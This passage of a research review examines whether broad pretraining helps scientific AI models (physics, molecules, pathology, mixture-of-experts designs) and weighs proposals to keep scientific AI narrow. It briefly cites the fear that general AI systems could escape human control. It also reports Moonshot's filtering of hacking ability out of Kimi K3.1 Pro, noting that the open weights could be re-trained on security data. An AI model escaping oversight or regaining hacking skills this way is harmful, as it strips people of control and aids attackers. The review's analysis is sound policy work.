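Pretraining on real physics was worse than no pretraining for all three targets, and worse than pretraining on a made-up rule. With a single simulation of Burgers' equation, the network pretrained on physics had a slightly lower error than the one trained from scratch (0.365 against 0.419), but the difference could have been due to chance. With two or more simulations, its error was clearly higher. For KdV, pretraining on physics gave a real advantage with one simulation, but the advantage was gone by four.

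To check whether the pretrained network simply needed longer to adapt, the researchers increased fine-tuning on Burgers' equation from 150 to 450 passes through the data, but the error stayed at 0.186. They suspect that pretraining on the other equations left the weights at a point from which training couldn't easily reach a good solution for Burgers' equation, but they didn't test this directly.

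The result counts somewhat against the idea that tasks with little data gain most, since 16 simulations is little data and the KdV error was still high. But pretraining on only four equations is very narrow, and the researchers didn't vary that number. In *RD-JEPA*, pretraining did help with new equations, but those equations all belonged to one family, whereas the September study mixed several kinds.

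### Sixteen labelled molecules

A chemist starting a new project may have measured only a few dozen molecules. FS-Mol, a benchmark for this situation, contains 5,120 assays with an average of 94 molecules each (*UniMatch*, 2025). The standard test gives a model 16 to 256 labelled molecules from an assay not in its training data, and repeats this with ten different selections (*Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

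*Molecular Prior Networks* (Gomoluch and Bradley, 2026) compares several methods on 111 of these assays and scores each one on how well it ranks molecules by strength, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The table compares ADKF-IFT, which first trains a network on thousands of other assays, with a statistical model fitted only to the new assay.

| Labelled molecules | New assay alone | With other assays | Gain |
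|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.163 | 0.298 | 0.135 |
| 32 | 0.214 | 0.349 | 0.135 |
| 64 | 0.262 | 0.391 | 0.129 |
| 128 | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.119 |
| 256 | 0.358 | 0.456 | 0.098 |

With 16 molecules, the model that also used other assays scored 0.298, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 58% for the model without them. The model without them would need roughly 100 molecules to do as well, so the other assays replaced about 85 measurements. This would save considerable work for a chemist who has to make and test each molecule.

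The gain shrinks, as the hypothesis predicts, but slowly. The last row covers only the 43 assays with enough molecules, so part of the final drop may come from the change in assays. The comparison also isn't fully matched, because ADKF-IFT learns its own description of each molecule while the single-assay model uses a fixed fingerprint.

Gomoluch and Bradley's own model, a transformer trained on the same assays, matched ADKF-IFT with 16 molecules but gained less from additional ones. Its lead over the single-assay model fell from 0.135 to 0.053. They also tried TabPFN, which had learned from a wide range of non-chemistry tables. With 16 molecules it scored 0.146, slightly below the model without any pretraining, so practice at learning from small datasets wasn't enough to produce a gain, even when data were extremely scarce.

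### Rare tumours and little-studied species

Doctors have few images of rare diseases, so pretraining should greatly improve models that diagnose them. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested this on sarcomas, rare cancers of bone and soft tissue, using one to eight cases per diagnosis. Every model pretrained on pathology images beat ResNet50, an older general-purpose image network. One of them, TITAN, did well with a single slide per diagnosis. The others did poorly with one slide, but some soon caught up as more slides were added.

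*ADFound* shows a similar pattern for a common disease. The model classifies people as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. With only 10% of the labelled data, its AUC fell by 1.9%, while those of three rival models fell by 5.0% to 5.8%. In both studies the models differ in design as well as pretraining, so neither study isolates what the other data contributed.

Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining helps most for species with little data. *Bombadil* (2026) describes a model that detects stress in plants from their electrical signals. Pretraining improved the match between the model's estimates and the true values 2.7 times as much for species with fewer labels as for the six with the most. However, when the researchers measured only whether the estimates rose and fell at the right times, pretraining helped the species with fewer labels no more than the other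 six. The baseline was a network with frozen random weights, which is easy to beat.

*LabelKAN* (2026) predicts where birds live, partly from which species tend to occur together. Predictions improved for most rare species, but they also improved for common ones, and they got worse for 7.5% of species.

### Unfamiliar tasks and tiny test sets

Some tasks have little data because few people have studied anything similar, so there may be no suitable data from other tasks either. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models of atomic forces can match models trained from scratch while using a small fraction of the data. But it warns of negative transfer when the target material is very different from the pretraining data. Developers working on unusual materials are therefore the least likely to find outside data that helps, even though they have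 the most to gain from it.

It is also hard to tell whether such a task has gained. Suppose a chemist has 94 molecules, trains on 16 and tests on the other 78. If her model is right 75% of the time, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 78) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. A real gain of 3 points could easily disappear in this noise, and an apparent gain of 5 could be luck. Using more molecules for testing would leave fewer for training. A benchmark can average over many assays, and with 157 of them the standard error falls to about 0.4 points if the assays are independent. That shows whether pretraining helps on a typical assay, but the chemist still can't be sure that it helps on hers.

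## Can modular models share learning and stay separable?

Modular models can reduce interference between domains, and some let developers remove a dataset's influence after training. But training on one domain improves performance on another through the parts of the network they share, which developers can't remove.

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on its own measurements, public databases and a hospital's records. Ideally, each source would improve predictions for the others where they overlap and not affect them elsewhere. If permission to use the hospital's records expired, the laboratory would also be able to remove their contribution without retraining the model. An ordinary network doesn't allow this, because every example has changed the same weights.

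### Inside a mixture of experts

A transformer layer first combines information from different positions in the input, a step called attention, and then processes each position separately. A mixture of experts usually replaces the second step with several parallel sub-networks, the experts. With four experts, of which the layer uses two, it works like this:

1. The router calculates a score for each expert from the layer's input, for example 2, 1, 0 and −1.
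2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
3. The layer keeps the two experts with the largest weights and skips the others. Many designs then rescale the two weights to add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The layer adds the two experts' outputs in those proportions. If the outputs are 10 and 20, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

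Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every input. If a shared expert outputs 3, the total becomes 15.7.

The router learns along with the experts, usually without domain labels. It may send almost everything to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. Each example updates only the routed experts it passes through, so two domains with conflicting gradients can use different weights. Every example still updates the attention layers and shared experts.

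### Separate experts for different equations

MoE-POT, the model in *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training*, simulates physical systems. Each layer has two shared experts and 16 routed experts, four of which it uses at a time. The model's developers chose this design after the preliminary experiment described earlier, in which mixing different equations did far more harm than mixing variants of one equation. That experiment used a small dense network, which uses all its weights for every input.

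MoE-POT, which is based on the dense network DPOT, was pretrained on six datasets. The table compares the two models' errors without fine-tuning and the number of weights each uses for one input.

| Data | DPOT, 122 million | MoE-POT, 90 million | DPOT, 493 million | MoE-POT, 288 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid with very low viscosity | 0.0569 | 0.0552 | 0.0576 | 0.0528 |
| Fluid with higher viscosity | 0.0071 | 0.0058 | 0.0061 | 0.0057 |
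| Compressible fluid | 0.0224 | 0.0096 | 0.0113 | 0.0091 |
| Shallow water | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0023 | 0.0030 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.0288 | 0.0342 | 0.0219 | 0.0300 |
| Flow in irregular shapes | 0.0113 | 0.0045 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |

The larger MoE-POT has 489 million weights in total, about as many as the larger DPOT, but takes about a third less time per prediction. It had a lower error than DPOT on four of the six datasets (the paper's text gives three, but its figures show four). DPOT, the dense model, did better on shallow water and on reaction and diffusion. This fits poorly with the theory, because the paper uses these two as its example of equations that conflict.

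Joint training may also have reduced accuracy in ways the experts didn't prevent. On four of the six datasets, a specialist with only 1 or 2 million weights had a lower error than any version of MoE-POT before fine-tuning, though one of the four differences was very small. These specialists were the best of several designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the other datasets. After fine-tuning on each dataset, MoE-POT had a lower error than the specialists on four of the six.

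The router's choices reveal which dataset an input came from. The researchers averaged the router's weights over each dataset, then assigned each new input to the dataset with the most similar average. In one layer, this method was right about 98% of the time. These differences between datasets developed during training, since early on the method identified only 2% of inputs from the low-viscosity fluid.

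But the router can treat datasets differently without giving each its own experts, because two datasets may use the same experts in different proportions. The datasets may also be easy to tell apart, because they contain different numbers of variables and the developers filled the unused variables with a constant.

### Twelve datasets instead of six

If experts prevent interference, adding more equations shouldn't make a model worse at the original ones. *AOT-POT* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three kinds of model on six datasets, and again from scratch on 12. The table gives the average error on the original six.

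| Model | Size | Trained on 6 datasets | Trained on 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT (dense) | Smallest | 0.0320 | 0.0294 |
| DPOT (dense) | Middle | 0.0227 | 0.0231 |
| DPOT (dense) | Largest | 0.0194 | 0.0164 |
| MoE-POT | Smallest | 0.0184 | 0.0289 |
| MoE-POT | Middle | 0.0146 | 0.0221 |
| MoE-POT | Largest | 0.0120 | 0.0156 |
| AOT-POT | Smallest | 0.0153 | 0.0194 |
| AOT-POT | Middle | 0.0123 | 0.0121 |
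| AOT-POT | Largest | 0.0112 | 0.0115 |

MoE-POT's error rose by 57% in the smallest version and by 30% in the largest. With six datasets it was far more accurate than the dense network, but with 12 its lead was only 2% to 5%. On this evidence, the experts helped much less with many equations than with a few.

The MoE-POT paper describes the same experiment with the middle-sized version and reports a different result. MoE-POT's average error stayed at about 0.019 while the dense network's rose from 0.025 to 0.031. Hong Wang is a joint first author of both papers. The two experiments used different batch sizes and weighted the datasets differently, which might explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, MoE-POT is weak evidence that routing protects a model as its data become more varied.

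AOT-POT has no separate experts, yet it was more accurate than MoE-POT in every row of the table. It adds about 3% more weights to DPOT, and these weights adjust how signals pass between layers according to the input. An experiment with a dense network shows why this might help. Lv and colleagues added about 40 weights that convert the network's inputs and outputs, fitted them to one dataset, froze them and retrained the rest of the network. A conversion fitted to shallow water halved the error on shallow water, while one fitted to a compressible fluid made the shallow-water error 99 times as large. Different equations may therefore need different representations more than different experts.

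### A claim to have eradicated negative transfer

In *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trained a model on two kinds of flow, through open channels and through porous material. The model's router sends each small patch of the simulation to one of two experts, and every patch also passes through a shared path. By the end of training, the router sent all held-out open-channel patches to one expert and all porous ones to the other. Errors on both kinds of flow were very low.

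This is a clean split, but the experiment doesn't test the claim in the title. Sharma and Sharma would need to compare the model with versions trained on each flow alone, and they report none. They also report no dense network trained on both flows. Perhaps the two flows would never have interfered, or perhaps they still do and each error would be lower without the other flow. In the discussion section, Sharma and Sharma make a more careful claim than the title, that the evidence establishes the split in routing and the low errors.

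### Experts for human and mouse DNA

*SPACE* applies the idea to gene regulation. The model learns from the same human and mouse data as Enformer. Each species has its own router, and both routers select from the same four experts. An extra term in the training objective encourages the use of different experts for different species. In the final layer, one expert came to process mainly human DNA, another mainly mouse DNA, and the other two both.

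The model predicted mouse signals better than Enformer and human signals about equally well, after a third as many training steps. Little of this performance seems to come from the experts in these layers. When the developers replaced the expert layers with ordinary ones in a half-sized model, the average score for recognising splice sites fell from 0.908 to 0.889, but the score for chromatin signals fell only from 0.571 to 0.565, and the score for regulatory elements stayed at 0.702. None of these experiments included a model trained on one species alone, so they don't measure transfer between human and mouse.

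The species also still share many of the same experts. Each router picks three of the four experts, so any two pieces of DNA have at least two in common in every layer with a router.

### Keeping only the experts a subject needs

If experts specialised by subject, a hospital could load only the medical ones and save memory. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried this with a language model of 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. For each subject, they kept the experts that its questions used most and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, an ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10 percentage points on a broad test of academic subjects, and with an eighth left it lost about 15.

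The ordinary model did badly because its experts had specialised in surface features of text, such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in every subject. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model, EMO, that must select experts for all the words in a document from the same limited pool. Different documents can have different pools, but documents about medicine tend to end up with similar ones, without being labelled as medical. The pool size varies at random during training so that the model will later work with subsets of experts of different sizes.

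EMO lost only about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it kept an eighth. With all its experts, it scored about the same as the ordinary model on academic subjects (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

These scores show that the model can handle a subject without most of its experts, but not whether the remaining experts also contain knowledge of other subjects. Someone who wanted to remove a subject would need to know that.

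### Training the parts separately

Another approach is to keep the parts apart during training and join them later. The simplest version is an adapter, such as the small additions that LoRA trains. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. However, adapters trained separately learn nothing from each other.

Developers can also train copies of a model on different subjects and average their weights, as ServiceNow did with Apriel. A developer who has kept all the copies can remove a subject by averaging the other copies, but nobody can remove it from the finished average alone.

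A third method, Branch-Train-Mix, also trains copies of a model on different subjects, but turns part of each copy into an expert. It averages the copies' remaining layers, including attention, and then trains the whole model on all the data together. That last stage trains the parts to work together, but also spreads each dataset's influence through the shared weights.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the joint stage. It starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner then trains a new expert beside a frozen copy of the public one, with the attention layers frozen too. Because all the new experts learn to work with the same frozen model, they can also work together when combined. Each owner also trains the part of the router that selects their expert, so nobody has to pool the private data.

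The table compares several ways of combining public text with mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best model trained further on one subject (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Separate models, weights averaged equally | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Mix, with the joint stage on public text only | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on everything, similar computation | 46.3 |
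| Mixture of experts trained on everything, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo did slightly better than a joint model trained with similar computation but only half the data. A joint model trained on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. Keeping the parts separate may have reduced accuracy, but the joint model's extra computation could also explain the gap. The comparison with Branch-Train-Mix is unfair to that method because it normally uses all the data in its joint stage.

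The experts helped one another on some tasks. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the combined model scored 71.0, while the public model scored 68.4 and each of the three subject models scored lower still. In a larger version with seven added experts, the combined model beat the news specialist at writing news (80.7 against 77.7). But it did worse than the matching specialists in mathematics (48.5 against 53.1), code (17.2 against 21.0) and poetry (62.2 against 67.5).

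### What stays behind when an expert goes

Shi and colleagues then removed the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, but its scores on the other tasks hardly changed, as a data owner would hope. The news articles had changed only the news expert and its part of the router, so removing those also removed everything the model had learned from the articles.

The same operation on an ordinary mixture of experts would leave much more behind. Its attention layers and shared experts have learned from every dataset, and its other experts have learned to use features shaped by all the data. In Sharma and Sharma's model, where the routing looks perfectly separate, the shared expert's typical output (0.522) is larger than that of either routed expert (0.304 and 0.381). Deleting the porous-flow expert would therefore leave a large component that had trained on porous flow throughout.

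The design that lets FlexOlmo remove a dataset cleanly also limits transfer between subjects. The news articles couldn't improve the attention layers, which were frozen, or the mathematics expert, which never trained on news. Any help between subjects had to come from combining finished experts. If a dataset had improved the shared layers, some of its influence would have remained there after its expert was removed.

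A model can also keep much of an ability after the related dataset is removed. The public model, which has no news expert, scored 76.0 at writing news, versus 80.7 for the full model. Its developers had already filtered out documents that a classifier labelled as news articles, so most of that ability probably came from other kinds of text.

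## Would keeping scientific AI narrow be costly?

Keeping scientific AI narrow would probably reduce accuracy only a little on tasks with plenty of data, and more on tasks with little. The size of the loss depends heavily on what counts as narrow. Most of the clear gains from breadth come from closely related data, such as other weather records or other drug assays, which the main proposals for narrow AI would let developers use. The proposals rule out powerful systems that can work on any subject and act on their own. Experiments on transfer measure only a small part of what science would lose without such systems.

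### What the proposals would allow

People who favor keeping scientific AI narrow want to get its benefits from limited systems, such as protein predictors and weather models, and to delay general systems or never build them. They worry that general systems could escape human control, and they think science can do well without taking that risk.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expects AI to develop as a growing range of services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources and time. Examples would include driving a car, designing a spacecraft and developing new services. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build a single system that pursues its own goals and improves itself.

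Drexler wants to limit a system's task, but not necessarily its knowledge. His main example is a translation program, which only turns text into other text but may need to know about sport, history and molecular biology to do that well. He expects a module that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics. He also lists ways to restrict a system further, such as limiting the information it receives, but his plan would keep most kinds of transfer.

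Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, instead judges AI systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and high capability. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he worries least about systems with only one, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow. He would allow systems with two, such as a capable general model that only answers questions, but only with major efforts to manage the risks. He would ban systems with all three, and cap the computation that developers can use. Developers could still combine several limited components into a more capable system, provided people can follow how it works.

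Neither proposal would stop a developer from training a protein model on other kinds of data. A stricter rule might allow each model to train on only one science. Inspectors might find compliance with that rule easier to check, but it would prevent more transfer.

### The argument from transfer

Someone who opposes narrow AI could argue from transfer as follows:

1. Training on more subjects makes a model better at each of them.
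2. The improvement is large enough to matter.
3. No cheaper method gives the same improvement.
4. A narrow policy therefore makes scientific models less accurate, and tempts competitors to break it.

Ho (2026) makes the fullest case for breadth in *Building an AI Polymath*. Ho is a cosmologist who founded Polymathic AI, the group that helped build Walrus and AION-1. She describes the present as an age of "fragmented genius", in which models like AlphaFold excel in one field but remain isolated from the others. She argues that scientific models should cross the boundaries between disciplines because natural phenomena do. She proposes a shared "Science Data Bank" that would start with fields that have conservation laws in common, such as fluid dynamics and astrophysics, then add fields with important problems or a good chance of positive transfer.

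Ho's "polymathic hypothesis" is that knowledge from other disciplines improves performance on specialised tasks, and she writes that researchers still have to work out how to measure this effect. One test she suggests is to pretrain a model on one field, fine-tune it on another, and compare it with a model trained only on the second field with the same amount of computation. In early tests, she reports, pretraining on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved fluid models for uses such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. These results are encouraging, but they all involve fluids, so they provide little evidence about whether training on fluids helps with proteins.

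She also expects shared vocabulary and similar types of data to predict which fields will help each other. Researchers haven't had much success with such predictions so far. Ho's plan to measure transfer between many pairs of fields would be valuable even if her hypothesis were wrong.

### Three kinds of breadth

The argument is much stronger for some kinds of breadth than for others.

| Kind of breadth | Example | Effect on accuracy |
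|---|---|---|
| Within a science | Adding mouse DNA to human DNA | Usually a small gain |
| Across sciences | Pretraining on particle jets before molecules | A gain with few molecules, a slight loss with many |
| Into language, planning and action | Starting a chemistry model from a language model's weights | A gain, though adding ordinary text later made the model worse |

A genome model's gain from training on mouse DNA doesn't show that it needs to know English, let alone how to plan. Aurora gained a lot from training on other data about the Earth. That would count against a rule limiting each model to a single dataset, but not against Aguirre's proposal, which would allow a model like Aurora.

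There is little evidence on whether learning to plan and act makes a model better at scientific prediction. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a language model to use scientific tools and found that it also solved more problems without them. But they trained it on solutions to scientific problems, so it may have learned more science rather than better planning. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a protein predictor would benefit from learning unrelated tasks, such as booking flights.

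Ho wants all three kinds of breadth. Her ideal system would combine scientific measurements with language and reasoning, and would work alongside agents that plan and carry out research. She calls the risks "governance problems, not showstoppers", but the risks she lists are overreliance on automated inference, overgeneralisation and biased data. They don't include Aguirre's main fear, which is that people will lose control of such systems. The two could therefore agree about transfer and still disagree about whether to build these systems.

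### Putting a price on the loss

An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy a narrow policy could lose. A laboratory has 1,000 measurements for predicting whether molecules are toxic and a million for predicting whether they dissolve in water. Suppose the error on each task halves whenever its data quadruple. Suppose also that broad training reduces error as much as 3,000 extra measurements would for toxicity and 10,000 would for solubility. Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of benefit as "effective data transferred".

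For toxicity, the broad model effectively has 4,000 measurements instead of 1,000, which halves its error. For solubility, it has only 1% more data, which hardly changes its error. The laboratory acts on 200 predictions a year for each task, and each wrong prediction wastes $10,000.

| | Toxicity | Solubility |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements available | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error of the narrow model | 20% | 5.00% |
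| Error of the broad model | 10% | 4.98% |
| Extra measurements needed to match it | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Price of one measurement | $500 | $2 |
| Total price of those measurements | $1.5 million | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost of the extra errors | $200,000 | $500 |

For solubility, the laboratory should accept the slightly worse model, because better data would take 40 years to pay for themselves. For toxicity, the narrow policy means it must either accept 20 more mistakes a year or spend $1.5 million to avoid them.

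These figures assume that the policy forbids all outside data. Suppose instead that it allows data from other toxicity tests, and that this data alone is worth 2,500 measurements. The narrow model's error then falls to about 10.7%. Its extra mistakes cost about $14,000 a year instead of $200,000, and the laboratory could match the broad model for $250,000. The policy costs much less because it now gives up only what the more distant data would have added. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' robot tests, most of the gain likewise came from one closely relevant dataset.

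Whether there is a cheaper substitute for breadth also depends on how many tasks the buyer has. If the broad model costs $5 million to train, a laboratory that cares only about toxicity would do better to spend $1.5 million on measurements. But a company with 20 such tasks would need $30 million worth of measurements, so the broad model would be much cheaper.

For some tasks, more data can't be bought or collected. A hospital sees only so many patients with a rare tumour, and nobody can go back and record the weather of the 1990s in greater detail. For these tasks, a policy of keeping models narrow would give up whatever accuracy broader training adds, unless it permits related data that are nearly as useful.

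### Narrow tools made from broad models

Developers can also train a broad model and then make specialists from it, either by fine-tuning it on one task or by distillation, where a smaller model is trained to copy the larger one's answers. Drexler lists distillation as one way to limit what a system knows.

He gave this approach more weight in his follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could easily adapt them to a single role, and he concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization". He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his earlier argument that putting such broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated.

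A rule about which systems people may use would sacrifice less accuracy than a rule about which systems companies may train, because someone has to build the broad model first. But the rule on use would also protect less, since the broad model would still exist and someone could steal or misuse it.

Modular models with separable experts are a compromise, since keeping the experts apart limits how much they can learn from one another.

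A cap on computation could reduce transfer even if the rules allowed broad data, because joint training often harms small networks and helps only larger ones. But many of the scientific models that have gained from related data, such as Aurora, are tiny compared with leading language models. Aguirre expects that narrow scientific models would fit well within his limits.

### Leaving hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

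A developer can leave one dangerous subject out of a general model instead of keeping the whole model narrow. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into general data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

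*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want it to advance the state of the art in hacking. To measure the effect, the company used recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The table adds two other models' scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

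| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data included | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the security data, probably because finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing code. K3.1 Pro was also trained further from K3, so it may have kept any security knowledge K3 had.

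Broad training did not make Kimi K3 good at everything. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 came close to leading American models on popular tests, but that a British institute found it far worse than them at hacking. K3.1 Pro then received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of subjects.

There is no sign that the omission seriously damaged the model's other abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains over K3 in every domain, including a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on long programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, which could have hidden a small loss. A better test would compare K3.1 Pro with the version that kept the security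 data, but Maier gives that version's score only for hacking. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison themselves, because the public model is the filtered one.

The case suggests that a developer can leave out a subject and still have a strong general model. But this may be partly because related subjects teach many of the same skills, in which case leaving one out is also weak protection. The omission may be reversible too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune the model on security data again.

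### Would competitors stay narrow?

General models can beat specialists without positive transfer, by being larger or better at reasoning. That may be why Intern-S1-Pro beat a much smaller biology model on most of the tasks both were tested on. Even if training on other sciences didn't help, a competitor might still prefer the larger general model, so evidence against transfer doesn't show that competitors would keep to a policy of building only narrow models.

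General systems can also do work that no predictor does. Ho expects them to gather research from different fields, clean datasets, set up software and search through huge numbers of possibilities. This could help science far more than a few points of accuracy would, and comparisons between joint and single-task training don't measure that benefit.

Aguirre replies that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need powerful tools rather than replacements. In *Engineering the future* he writes that by staying with tools "we may lose surprisingly little". He admits that slower cures for diseases would be "a real cost". But he thinks it is better to wait, because humanity can still build general systems once it knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone would then share the benefits. The exceptions include people who die in the meantime of diseases that a general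 system would have cured. How much their deaths should count against waiting depends on how much sooner the cures would come and how likely a disaster is. Transfer experiments can't determine either.

Drexler and Aguirre both doubt that competition makes general agents worth building. Drexler argued in 2019 that companies and armies want particular services, which they can get without such agents. Aguirre thinks a race between countries would be self-defeating because the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. But Drexler later wrote that general agents now seemed likely anyway, because language models had made them easier to build. If he is right, developers would be tempted to break a policy of keeping AI narrow mainly because general systems are useful and accessible, even if a narrow model predicted toxicity as well as a general one.
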